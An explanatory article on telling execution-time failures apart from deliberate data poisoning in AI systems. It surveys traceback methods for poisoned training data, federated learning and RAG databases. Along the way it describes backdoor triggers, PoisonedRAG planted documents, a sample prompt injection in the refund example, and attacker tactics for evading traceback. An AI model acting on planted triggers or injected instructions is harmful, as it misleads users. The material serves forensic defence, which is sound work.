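# Telling execution-time failures from deliberate data poisoning when an AI system goes wrong

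## Where an AI system's errors can come from

When an AI system gives a wrong answer, the cause may be data that an attacker planted for it to learn from or look up, or an unintended mistake that arose while the system was running. The two need different repairs. Planted data keeps producing wrong answers, for other users too, until somebody finds and removes it, but removing data does not fix a one-off mistake. Separate lines of research deal with the two causes. Poisoning forensics traces a wrong output back to the planted data responsible, a process researchers call traceback. Failure localization, which many papers call failure attribution, starts from a failed run and looks for the component and the step that went wrong.

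### One answer, from training data to reply

A hypothetical online shop uses an assistant to answer customers' questions. The shop's policy gives customers 30 days to claim a refund. A customer who bought a kettle 60 days ago asks about returning it, and the assistant replies that the kettle qualifies because customers have 90 days to claim a refund. The wrong number could have entered the system at several points.

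The earliest source of errors is training. The assistant runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines the training stage as the one in which a model learns its parameters, the numbers that fix its outputs, by reducing its error on the training data. A large language model is usually trained more than once. Pre-training on an enormous body of text gives it general knowledge, and fine-tuning on a smaller set fits it to a job. The shop's model might be fine-tuned on a few thousand old exchanges between customers and staff. Some training examples also carry a label, the answer that whoever prepared the data took to be right. A clerk can attach the wrong label by mistake, the old exchanges can date from a year when the shop did allow 90 days,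 and an attacker can add fake exchanges. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes checking every sample as impractical because the datasets are so large and varied.

Training produces a set of parameters but no record of which example taught which answer, and an error in them can go unnoticed. Zhao and colleagues point out that a deep neural network has enough capacity to memorise odd samples without getting much worse at ordinary ones, and attackers use that spare capacity to build a backdoor. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, the trigger for an image classifier is a square of white pixels. The shop's assistant might quote 30 days to everybody except customers whose message contains a certain phrase. An attacker with access to the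 model can also alter its parameters directly, which is one form of model poisoning.

Shops change their policies more often than they want to retrain a model, so the assistant probably looks up the refund period using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead of relying on its parameters. For each question, a search component fetches documents from a database, and the model uses them to write its answer. Many such systems turn the question and every stored document into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and fetch the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the long-term memory of AI agents in these terms. This kind of search measures only similarity, and a refund page from three years ago or one that a stranger wrote last night is about as similar to a question about refunds as the current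 page is.

If the assistant can also act, by looking up an order or issuing the refund, it is an agent, which is software that takes in information from its environment and chooses its own actions to pursue a goal someone else set. When it acts through another program, it makes a tool call, a structured request whose result is returned to the model as new input. Errors at this stage can occur without bad data. Wang and colleagues list agents that call tools that do not exist, pass the wrong parameters, or take actions that contradict their own earlier reasoning. They also regard hallucination, the generation of text that contradicts facts or logic, as unavoidable in current language models.

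The trajectory is the ordered record of all this. Wang and colleagues write it as $\sigma = (s_0, a_1, s_1, \dots, a_t, s_t)$, where each $s$ is a state of the system and each $a$ is an action that leads to the next state. In the kettle example, $s_0$ contains the customer's question. Action $a_1$ is a search of the policy database, and $s_1$ adds the page it found. Action $a_2$ is the order lookup, and $s_2$ adds the purchase date. Action $a_3$ is writing the reply.

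In practice an investigator reconstructs the trajectory from logs, which vary in what they record. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods by ten criteria, including whether a method keeps the inputs and results of each operation, the timing and cost, any reasoning the model wrote out, and the permissions it held. They warn that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. None of the ten criteria covers who wrote a retrieved document or when, which matters a good deal for the refund. The shop would have to look in the database's own history for this provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, who supplied or changed it, and when.

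### Four causes, two distinctions

At least four causes would produce the kettle reply. Somebody may have planted training examples in which the shop grants refunds after 90 days. Somebody may have planted a false policy page in the database. The database may hold a genuine but outdated policy page from when the limit was 90 days. Or the search may have fetched the correct page, which allows 30 days for refunds and 90 for exchanges, and the agent may have taken the wrong number from it.

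The trajectory narrows down the cause of the error but does little to show whether there was an attacker. If the page in $s_1$ gives 90 days for refunds, the possible causes are a planted page and an outdated one. If it gives 30, they are planted training data and a misreading of the page. Either way, one possible cause is an attack and the other is an accident. Odd wording might reveal a planted page, but a competent attacker will avoid it. To tell a planted page from an outdated one, the shop needs the page's provenance. To tell planted training data from a misreading, it needs the training data or some way of rerunning the system with one thing changed.

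Execution-time failure and data poisoning differ both in when the cause of the error entered and in whether anybody intended the harm. An execution-time failure is a wrong outcome whose cause arose during the run, without an attacker, where a run is the handling of one request from question to reply. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration, before the run, of data that a system learns from or retrieves, in order to make it behave wrongly. Errors can also have an accidental cause that enters before the run, or a deliberate cause that enters during it.

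| | Nobody intended it | Somebody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| The cause entered before the run | Accidental data error: a clerk's wrong label on a training example; the outdated refund page | Data poisoning: planted training examples, with or without a backdoor; the planted refund page |
| The cause entered during the run | Execution-time failure: the agent takes the exchange limit for the refund limit, invents a number, or looks up the wrong order | Attack through the input: a message or image that an attacker crafted to make the running system go wrong |

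An investigator who considers only execution-time failure and deliberate poisoning will draw wrong conclusions. Seeing that the page really does give 90 days, they will rule out a misreading by the agent and conclude that somebody poisoned the database, when the page is just outdated. Wrong labels can be misjudged in the same way. In a label-flipping attack, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, the attacker changes the labels of chosen samples to wrong ones and leaves the samples themselves alone. A flipped label and a clerk's mistake can be the same entry in the same file, and whether any evidence can then show intent is a separate, hard question.

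The lower right-hand corner has an established literature. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guides to software risks, treats it separately from poisoning. OWASP's *2. Input threats* covers attackers who craft inputs to a deployed system, while its *3. Development-time threats* lists data poisoning among the dangers of the environment where engineers collect data and train models. One kind of input attack is evasion, a small change to an input that makes a model misclassify it. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs. Another kind is prompt injection, text that makes a language model behave in ways its developer did not intend. For example, the kettle's owner might write that the shop has just extended its refund period to 90 days and that the assistant must honour this.

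Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* distinguishes prompt injection from poisoning by how long the effects last. The effect of an injection typically ends with the session, while poisoned data affects every user until somebody removes it or retrains the model. This helps show whether the fault lies in the session or in the data, but not whether anyone caused it deliberately, since an outdated page persists as long as a planted one. Prompt injection can also be accidental or deliberate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the input may come from a legitimate user or a malicious actor. A customer who innocently pastes in another shop's 90-day terms could produce the same reply as one who is trying to deceive the system.

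Two cases could fit more than one row of the table. An attacker plants a document in a retrieval database before the run, but the system reads it during the run, so Vectra AI classes the database as a runtime target. A backdoor attack needs planted training data and then a trigger in the live input, and Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both. The table classifies cases by when the bad data entered the system, so both belong in the upper row.

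### What the official definitions count as poisoning

In the glossary of their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2e2025), Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks as those in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. Data poisoning is the kind in which the adversary controls part of the training data. By these definitions, poisoning requires an attacker. The taxonomy explicitly excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures such as inaccuracy outside adversarial use.

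Planting the refund page is not data poisoning under NIST's definition, because nobody trained a model on the page. NIST uses a separate term, resource control, for an attacker's control of outside material that a model takes in while answering, and gives RAG systems as the main example. Zhao and colleagues likewise define data poisoning as the deliberate injection of malicious samples into a training dataset.

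OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, uses the term "poisoning" loosely. The entry covers the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data (embedding is the conversion of text into vectors) to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases, and OWASP calls this an integrity attack. But its examples include two problems that can occur without an attacker: users unknowingly feeding in sensitive information, and unverified training data raising the risk of erroneous outputs.

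The 2026 edition reportedly makes the wider reading explicit. Vectra AI, a vendor, quotes the new entry as describing "attacks and failures" in which "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts". OWASP's own page for the edition (OWASP, 2026) summarises the list without reproducing the entry, so the wording rests on the vendor's quotation. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, by the security training company HackerDNA, paraphrases the entry and mentions only an adversary as the cause, though it too extends poisoning to retrieval and to pipelines that take in content without validation. If Vectra AI's quotation is accurate, a careless import script that overwrites the current refund page with last year's could count as poisoning under OWASP's definition, but not under NIST's.

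The definition of poisoning above keeps NIST's requirement of a deliberate attacker, because anyone tracing a wrong answer needs to find out whether there was one, and a term that covers both possibilities wouldn't help. NIST's restriction to training data is harder to justify here, since an organization has to find and remove a planted page in its database just as it would planted training examples. The definition therefore covers data that a system retrieves as well as data it learns from.

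None of this shows how common each cause is. Vectra AI searched several industry surveys and analysts' reports and found no figure for how often data poisoning occurs. OWASP's 2026 ranking drew on recorded incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. According to HackerDNA, the dominant category was Misinformation, meaning output that is wrong but credible enough for somebody to act on. This doesn't show that accidents outnumber attacks, because the category is defined by the output rather than its cause and would also include a wrong but credible refund reply based on a planted page.

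### What each line of research asks

Poisoning forensics comes from security research and starts by assuming an attacker, whereas failure localization grew out of maintaining running systems, where intent plays little part. The AgentOps survey by Wang and colleagues opens with two examples of an "anomaly", both classed that way because the task failed: an agent that hallucinates while summarising web search results, and a simulated auction that collapses because an attack on one buyer produces absurdly high bids.

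| | Poisoning forensics | Failure localization |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which planted data caused this wrong output? | Which component went wrong in this run, and at which step? |
| Given | A wrong output, and access to the training data or document database behind it | The trajectory of a failed run, sometimes with the correct result for comparison |
| Returns | The training examples or documents responsible | A component and a step |

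Localization usually aims to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake in a failed run whose correction alone would have led to success. Wang and colleagues consider this kind of definition too narrow, because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on prompts written before the run, and because a run can finish without any visible fault and still give a wrong answer. They therefore count as an error anything before, during or after execution that interrupts a task or keeps the system from completing it effectively.

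The outdated refund page is a hard case for both methods. Poisoning forensics might well trace the reply to that page, but no attacker planted it. Failure localization could identify the search, $a_1$, as the step that failed, since a correct page at that point would have corrected the reply. It would identify the same step if an attacker had planted the page.

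## Tracing a wrong prediction to poisoned training data

An investigator who suspects planted training data has to find the examples that led the model to its wrong answer. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, describe what they believe is the first method for doing this with deep neural networks. The investigator repeatedly finds and sets aside groups of training examples that the wrong answer did not depend on. The examples left are the suspected poison.

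To use the method, the investigator must have the model, its training procedure, the entire training set, and the exact input that went wrong together with the model's output. They don't need to know what kind of attack it was, what the trigger looks like, or how many examples the attacker planted, as long as those make up at most half of the training set. Many real cases are ruled out because the investigator can't get the entire training set. The shop in the kettle example could supply its own fine-tuning exchanges, but it probably doesn't have the data another company used to pre-train the model.

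### Eliminating the innocent examples

A simple example is the BadNet attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The attacker pastes a yellow square onto some images and gives them all the same wrong label, such as "truck". Shan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data, or about 5,000 images. The model classifies images without the square normally but tends to label anything with a yellow square a truck. Suppose the investigator has a picture of a dog with a yellow square, $x_a$, and the model's wrong answer, $y_a$ = truck.

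The first step is to estimate how each training image affected the model. Retraining 50,000 times, leaving out a different image each time, would take far too long, so Shan and colleagues use a gradient instead. A classifier's loss for a given label is $\ell = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label. The gradient lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. For every training image $x$ they compute

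$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F(x), \text{NULL})$$

where $F$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of its last layer, and NULL is an artificial answer that gives every class the same probability, as if the model had learned nothing from $x$. The gradient therefore describes how the parameters would have to move for the model to forget the image. A frog with a yellow square and an airplane with a yellow square look nothing alike, but both taught the model to answer "truck" when the square is present, so their gradients end up close together.

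Next, a fast variant of k-means clustering splits the images into two groups by their gradients. Ideally, one group contains only clean images, and the other contains all the poisoned images and the remaining clean ones.

The investigator then tests each group by removing it. Retraining from scratch would again be slow, so Shan and colleagues approximate removal by fine-tuning the existing model. If $D$ is the full training set and $D_1$ the group under test, they look for parameters that minimise

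$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1}\ell(F(x),\text{NULL})+\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1}\ell(F(x),y)$$

The first sum pushes the model towards knowing nothing about the images in $D_1$, and the second keeps its answers to all the others as they were. Call the fine-tuned model $F^-$. The investigator clears $D_1$ if

$$\ell(F(x_a),y_a)\ \ge\ \ell(F^-(x_a),y_a)$$

Both losses are for the wrong label, so a low loss means that the attack is working well. The inequality clears a group when the model makes the mistake at least as confidently without it. (The sentence introducing the inequality in the paper has this backwards, and describes an attack confidence that does not increase.)

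In the BadNet case, the original model's loss on the event averages 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for "truck". Removing an innocent group lowers the loss to 0.02, or 98%, because the poisoned images then make up a larger share of the remaining data. Removing the poisoned group raises the loss to 6.91, or a probability of about 0.1%. A model that was only unsure would give each of the ten classes 10%, for a loss of 2.3, so the model evidently now predicts another class, presumably the right one.

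The investigator sets the cleared group aside, splits the remaining images in two again, and repeats this until neither half passes the test. Tracing a BadNet attack on CIFAR-10 took 3.2 rounds on average.

How much does passing the test prove? Shan and colleagues give a short argument for an idealised model that fits its training distribution perfectly. Let $\alpha$ be the innocent share of the data before the removal and $\alpha^-$ the share afterwards, and let $L_b$ and $L_p$ be a model's average losses on innocent and poisoned inputs. The original model minimises $\alpha L_b+(1-\alpha)L_p$, and the new one minimises the same expression with $\alpha^-$ in place of $\alpha$. Each model must do at least as well as the other on its own mixture, which gives two inequalities. Multiplying the first by $\alpha^-$ and the second by $\alpha$ and adding them cancels the $L_b$ terms and leaves

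$$(\alpha-\alpha^-)\,\bigl(L_p(F)-L_p(F^-)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0$$

So if the removal lowers the loss on poisoned inputs, $\alpha^-$ cannot be larger than $\alpha$, and the remaining data is at least as heavily poisoned as before. A second theorem covers models trained by gradient descent on a sample, but it assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

This is weaker than showing that the cleared group is free of poison. If a fifth of the training set is poisoned, removing a group that is one-twentieth poison makes the rest more heavily poisoned, just as removing a clean group would. The preprint, *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021), concludes that a cleared group contains no poison the attack needed, while the published version concludes only that the group is less responsible than the rest. The published version also reports that,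 in practice, cleared groups contained only innocent data. That can't be strictly true, because the method missed a few poisoned examples in every configuration, and these must have been in a cleared group. The missed examples seem to have had little effect, though. When one attack was repeated without them, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples were left out.

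### Why the search works on groups

It would be simpler to score every training example separately and accuse the highest scorers. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, do this by estimating how the loss on the event would change if one example $z$ were missing from a training set of $n$:

$$\Delta\ell\ \approx\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x_a,y_a)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$$

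$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with a row and a column for every parameter. Because it is so large, the calculation takes a lot of computation, and the approximation is poor for deep networks. When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace the BadNet attack on CIFAR-10, precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that they found) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

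Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to what they call a group effect. An attack needs a critical mass of poisoned examples, and no single one contributes much. If the attacker planted 5,000 images with yellow squares, deleting one leaves 4,999 that have the same effect, so the model hardly changes. Testing every subset is infeasible because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the training set. Clustering by gradient reduces the search to a handful of large groups.

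Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples may not learn the backdoor, but that mixing the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format can plant it reliably. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear what the bad behaviour depends on. The clean ones make this clear because they look the same but lack the trigger. This is a problem for the elimination method, which assumes that removing innocent data does not weaken an attack. If the clean examples helped to plant the backdoor, removing them could raise the loss on the event, and the investigator would then keep innocent data under suspicion.

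### Results on six attacks

Shan and colleagues tested six types of attack across nine attack-dataset pairs, with 1,000 successful attack inputs for each pair. In the BadNet, Trojan and Physical Backdoor attacks, the attacker changes the labels as well as the images. Anyone can trigger Physical Backdoor by wearing a real pair of eyeglasses. The other three attacks leave the labels correct. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew alter training images imperceptibly so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture, without any trigger. Malware Backdoor makes a detector accept malicious programs.

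| Attack | Dataset (training examples) | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11.2 |
| BadNet | ImageNet (1,281,167) | 99.1% | 99.1% | 142.5 |
| Trojan | VGGFace (2,622,000) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 208.9 |
| Physical Backdoor | Wenger Face (762) | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2.1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19.2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet (1,281,167) | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202.0 |
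| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21.4 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet (1,281,167) | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194.3 |
| Malware Backdoor | EMBER (600,000) | 99.2% | 98.2% | 57.7 |

For BadNet on CIFAR-10, these percentages mean that the method found about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. The times are for one machine with one graphics processor. Most of the work can easily be split across machines, and using five cut the longest run from 209 minutes to about 50.

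Existing defences did much worse when Shan and colleagues turned them into forensic tools. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, had a precision of 98.7% on BadNet with CIFAR-10 but found nothing for the eyeglasses or the malware. Two detectors that look for outliers among the training images had precisions of only 35% to 58% on Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew.

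The paper also considers an attacker who knows how the traceback works and tries to evade it. The attacker might disguise the poison so that its gradients resemble those of innocent examples, add harmless examples that fill the gap between the two groups, split the poison into two separate clusters, or plant two triggers and use both in the same input. Disguising the poison and filling the gap both ruin the attack before they hide the poison. In the Trojan attack, a disguise that lowered precision from 99.5% to 95.9% also cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%. Splitting the poison weakened the attack much less, but the examples still shared a trigger and a target, and precision and recall stayed around 97%. The paper's overview gives the worst loss of precision or recall as under 4%, but its tables show a somewhat larger drop, from 99.8% to 94.1%, when the attacker filled the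 gap with 10,000 extra examples.

All these tests start from an input that really did exploit planted data, apart from a smaller trial on errors without poisoning.

### When several parties supply the data

Finding the poisoned examples does not reveal who planted them. Shan and colleagues leave that to provenance records, which might show that the flagged images all came from one supplier. But organisations that are not allowed to share their data, such as hospitals with patient records, sometimes train a model together instead. The investigator then cannot inspect individual examples and has to work out which participant is responsible.

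Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, address this problem for training under secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique in which several servers calculate with data that none of them can read. They build on a score that Hammoudeh and Lowd published in 2022, Gradient Aggregated Similarity (GAS). GAS uses copies of the model saved at intervals during training. At each saved point $t$, with parameters $\theta_t$ and learning rate $\eta_t$ (the size of the training step), it compares the gradient of a training example $z$ with that of the misclassified input $\hat z$:

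$$I(z,\hat z)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_t;z),\ \nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_t;\hat z)\bigr)$$

A cosine near 1 means learning from $z$ also moved the model towards the wrong answer. An earlier method, TracInCP, multiplied the two gradients without correcting for their lengths, so examples with large gradients could dominate the result.

UTrace combines these scores into one score per data owner. Rose and colleagues average only each owner's highest scores, typically the top 32, because averaging over all of an owner's examples would hide a few poisoned ones among thousands of clean ones. They store compressed gradients during training, so nobody has to supply the data again for the investigation.

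They also object to tests that unlearn one owner's data and check whether the mistake disappears. If two owners both hold copies of the poison, unlearning either owner's data leaves the other copy in place, so the mistake persists and both owners look innocent. A GAS score doesn't change with the number of copies. Shan and colleagues' method has some protection because it clusters identical examples into the same group, but Rose and colleagues point out that the method's approximate unlearning also differs from true retraining in ways that an attacker can exploit.

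To demonstrate this, Rose and colleagues designed attacks against a method that unlearns each owner's data in turn. In one, the backdoor turns every class into a different wrong class, so it works only while the model can still recognise the true class. Unlearning an honest owner's data damages that ability and the backdoor with it, which makes the honest owner look guilty. When they combined this with random noise in the poisoned labels, with one guilty owner among ten, the unlearning method scored 0.315 and UTrace scored 1 on a ranking measure where 1 means the guilty owner always comes first. A random ordering would score about 0.29.

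Its results on standard attacks are more mixed. Rose and colleagues set the accusation threshold so that ordinary errors would rarely trigger it, and spread the poison over one to four of the ten owners. Against BadNet on CIFAR-10, UTrace identified 99.8% of guilty owners when there was one and 95.5% when there were four. Against Witches' Brew, it identified half when there was one and none when there were four. Against Sleeper Agent, another attack that leaves labels unchanged, the unlearning method did better than UTrace, but both found fewer than 10% of the guilty owners when there were four. Shan and colleagues reported 97% to 98% for Witches' Brew, but their investigator could see every training image, so the results aren't directly comparable.

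Federated learning is another way of keeping data private. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server, which combines them over many rounds. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FLTracer*, traced attackers by looking for sudden changes in a client's behaviour from round to round. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, start from a wrong prediction instead. The server keeps the model and the clients' updates from every tenth round or so. If $g_t^{(i)}$ is client $i$'s update in round $t$, $w_t$ the model at that point and $\alpha_t$ the learning rate, the client's score is

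$$s_i=-\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top}g_t^{(i)}$$

which estimates how far the client's updates lowered the loss on the wrong label $y$ for the input $x$.

Using this score alone leads to false accusations, because an honest client with many pictures of trucks pushes the model towards "truck" for almost any input, including the dog with the yellow square. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, $s'_i$, using an unrelated input such as random pixels, with the same label "truck". The honest client scores high on both inputs, while a malicious client scores high only on the picture with the trigger. The server clusters the clients by the two scores, keeps the clusters whose average $s_i$ is positive, and flags as malicious those with a low ratio of $s'_i$ to $s_i$.

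Jia and colleagues tested this method on five datasets and three attacks, with a fifth of the clients malicious. It classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations and at least 95% of them in each of the others. They also adapted Shan and colleagues' method, and even gave it access to the clients' private data. On CIFAR-10 under one common attack, it identified all 20 malicious clients but also misclassified 10 of the 80 honest ones as malicious. According to Jia and colleagues, it is also less accurate in ordinary training when some classes have many more examples than others. Their own method requires the server to store the updates before anyone knows of an attack. This took about 15 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, and the amount grows with the size of the model.

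### Language models

A language model's wrong output is text instead of a label, but it still has a loss and a gradient, so similar scores apply. The main difficulty is scale, because Shan and colleagues fine-tune on the entire training set each time they test a group, which is feasible for CIFAR-10 but not for the text used to train a large language model.

Tracing works best so far on small fine-tuning sets. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instructions, 250 of them poisoned. The trigger was the prefix "TY", which changed the sentiment of the reply. They then used six existing gradient methods, including influence functions, to rank the training examples by their estimated influence on a triggered reply. Between 2.5% and 9.8% of the top 100 examples were poisoned. Since 5% of all the examples were poisoned,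 most of these rankings were about as good as picking at random.

Li and colleagues' own method, RepT, was right at least 99.9% of the time. It uses the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes between input and output, instead of parameter gradients. For each example, it combines the activations at the end of the prompt with a gradient showing how they would have to change to produce the start of the reply, then compares the result with the same measurement for the bad output. Li and colleagues think the older methods failed because clean and poisoned examples closely resemble each other and because parameter gradients depend heavily on the length of the reply. But the test may have been easy for RepT, since every poisoned prompt began with the same two letters as the prompt under investigation, which should help any method that compares prompts.

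In another experiment, Li and colleagues imitated the errors and outdated facts in ordinary training data by replacing silver's chemical symbol with sodium's, or Canada with Korea. RepT found most of these false statements too. An example with a high score therefore resembles the source of a bad output, whether somebody planted it or got a fact wrong.

On a comparable set of 5,000 examples, RepT took 22 minutes with a 7-billion-parameter model and about five hours with a 70-billion-parameter one. Influence functions ran out of memory on the larger model. If RepT's running time grows in proportion to the data, a million examples would take around 1,000 hours with the larger model on the same hardware.

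Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) describe a much faster method, SimpleLoRIF, in *Follow the Gradient*. It computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, compresses them heavily, and leaves out the correction by $H^{-1}$. It processed all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning set in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. They tested it on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, but not on a planted backdoor. They checked whether the insecure examples scored higher than closely matched secure ones. For a randomly chosen pair, the insecure example scored higher 60.4% of the time with one model and 86.5% with another, where guessing would give 50%.

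A score of 86.5% is enough for Reddy and colleagues' purpose, which is to discard the riskiest fifth of a dataset before training, but it is far too low to support an accusation. It means that an average of 13.5% of the clean examples rank above a poisoned one. If the same held across the full set of 939,343, about 127,000 clean examples would rank above a typical poisoned one.

Pre-training makes the search harder still. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Planting a backdoor took a few hundred poisoned documents, and that number hardly changed with the size of the model or the dataset. The poisoned share of the largest dataset can therefore be about 43 times smaller than that of the smallest. In most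 attacks where traceback succeeded, poison made up a far larger share of the data, such as 10% in the BadNet test and 5% in RepT's.

Rose and colleagues suggest that if only a few examples are to change a model's behaviour, each must have a strong effect, so its gradient should stand out more. Their results on Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent, which use little poison, don't support this. Neither RepT nor SimpleLoRIF has been shown to work on planted documents in a pre-training corpus, so for now large-scale tracing is a way to shortlist fine-tuning examples for closer inspection.

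An investigator can easily search the corpus for the bad output, but an attacker can defeat that search. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to give secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training text. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of the total. The researchers wanted to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same technique. An investigator would then have to look for text that caused the bad output without containing it.

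Missing records are another obstacle. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that developers of code-completion models do not keep the gradients that tracing in federated learning relies on. An investigator can recompute some of them only with the full training set, and doing so takes extra computation.

The choice of attribution method can also affect who gets the blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that relying on one family of methods can give an incomplete picture of which data mattered, and warned that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A supplier accused because of a single score would have good reason to ask for results from another method, or from a model retrained without the suspect data.

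Even a correct trace may implicate the wrong person. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines attackers who insert material into web pages they don't own, and tracks whether it gets through crawling and filtering into the training data. If it does, the web address in the provenance record identifies the site that hosted the material, but the site's owner may have had no part in the attack.

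## Tracing a wrong answer to planted documents

Planting a false refund page in the shop's database doesn't change the language model, so searching the training data, as Shan and colleagues do, would not lead back to the page. Their method also needs gradients, which the owner often can't compute, because many companies rent both the language model and the search model from a provider and can only send them text and read the output.

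In other ways retrieval makes the investigation easier. The possible causes are documents, which a person can read, and deleting one takes effect at the next question without retraining. Finding the planted documents is hard because the databases that researchers use for tests typically hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and the attacker usually plants only five per question. Deleting genuine documents by mistake also harms other answers that depend on them.

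The standard test attack is PoisonedRAG. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes texts with two parts. The first part resembles the question, so that the search ranks the text highly, and the second supports the false answer. In the simpler version, the first part is a copy of the question. A stronger version, for attackers who know the search model's parameters, adjusts the wording of the first part to bring the text's vector closer to the question's.

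### Judging the retrieved documents one at a time

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which it describes as the first traceback system for RAG. The system starts from a question and a wrong answer a user has reported. The assistant's own search component fetches the top K documents for the question, where K is the number the assistant normally reads. A language model checks separately whether each document pushes towards the reported answer. The system removes the flagged documents, searches again, and repeats this until K documents have passed.

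Suppose K is 5 and an attacker has planted four pages that state a 90-day refund period. The first search returns three of them and two genuine pages. The model flags the three planted pages and passes the two genuine ones. The second search returns the same two genuine pages, the fourth planted page and two more genuine ones. The model flags the planted page and passes the rest. The third search returns the four genuine pages that have already passed and one new genuine page. All five pass, so the loop ends with four pages flagged. The next customer who asks about refunds will get an answer based only on pages that passed.

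The judging model receives the question, the reported answer and one document. It must use no other knowledge and decide whether the document tries to induce that answer, "regardless of whether it is correct". It must reason step by step and explain itself briefly before giving a verdict. Because it does not check facts, if the database also held a genuine page from the year when the limit was 90 days, the model would have the same grounds for flagging that page as for flagging the planted ones.

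Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three question sets: Natural Questions, from Google searches; MS-MARCO, from Bing searches; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They used both versions of PoisonedRAG and a third attack that replaces the supporting text with an instruction to give the false answer. For each attack and question set, they collected 50 wrong answers, with five planted texts per question and K set to 5. GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged the documents.

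RAGForensics correctly classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of the texts. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. These rates cover only the texts that the search fetched, and the figures imply that about half of those were planted. On Natural Questions, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the genuine texts, or about two in 250.

The comparison methods were less reliable. A filter for unusual wording missed every planted text on Natural Questions. Asking the assistant's model to explain which texts it had used worked better, with 83.4% to 100% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also adapted Shan and colleagues' method, which was designed for training data. They had a language model sort the five retrieved texts into two groups and answer the question from each, then blamed the group that reproduced the wrong answer. This adaptation scored only 66.6%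 to 83.1% on PoisonedRAG, though it roughly matched RAGForensics on the planted instructions. These results are weak evidence about the original method, because the adaptation keeps the clustering but drops the gradients and the unlearning.

Stopping a false answer does not always produce the right one. After Zhang and colleagues deleted the flagged texts, the attacks on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO never succeeded, and those on HotpotQA succeeded 6% to 12% of the time. But the assistant answered correctly in only 40% to 84% of cases. Adding a short text with the correct answer, tagged so that the model would be more likely to use it, raised this to at least 96%, but this requires someone to know the correct answer first.

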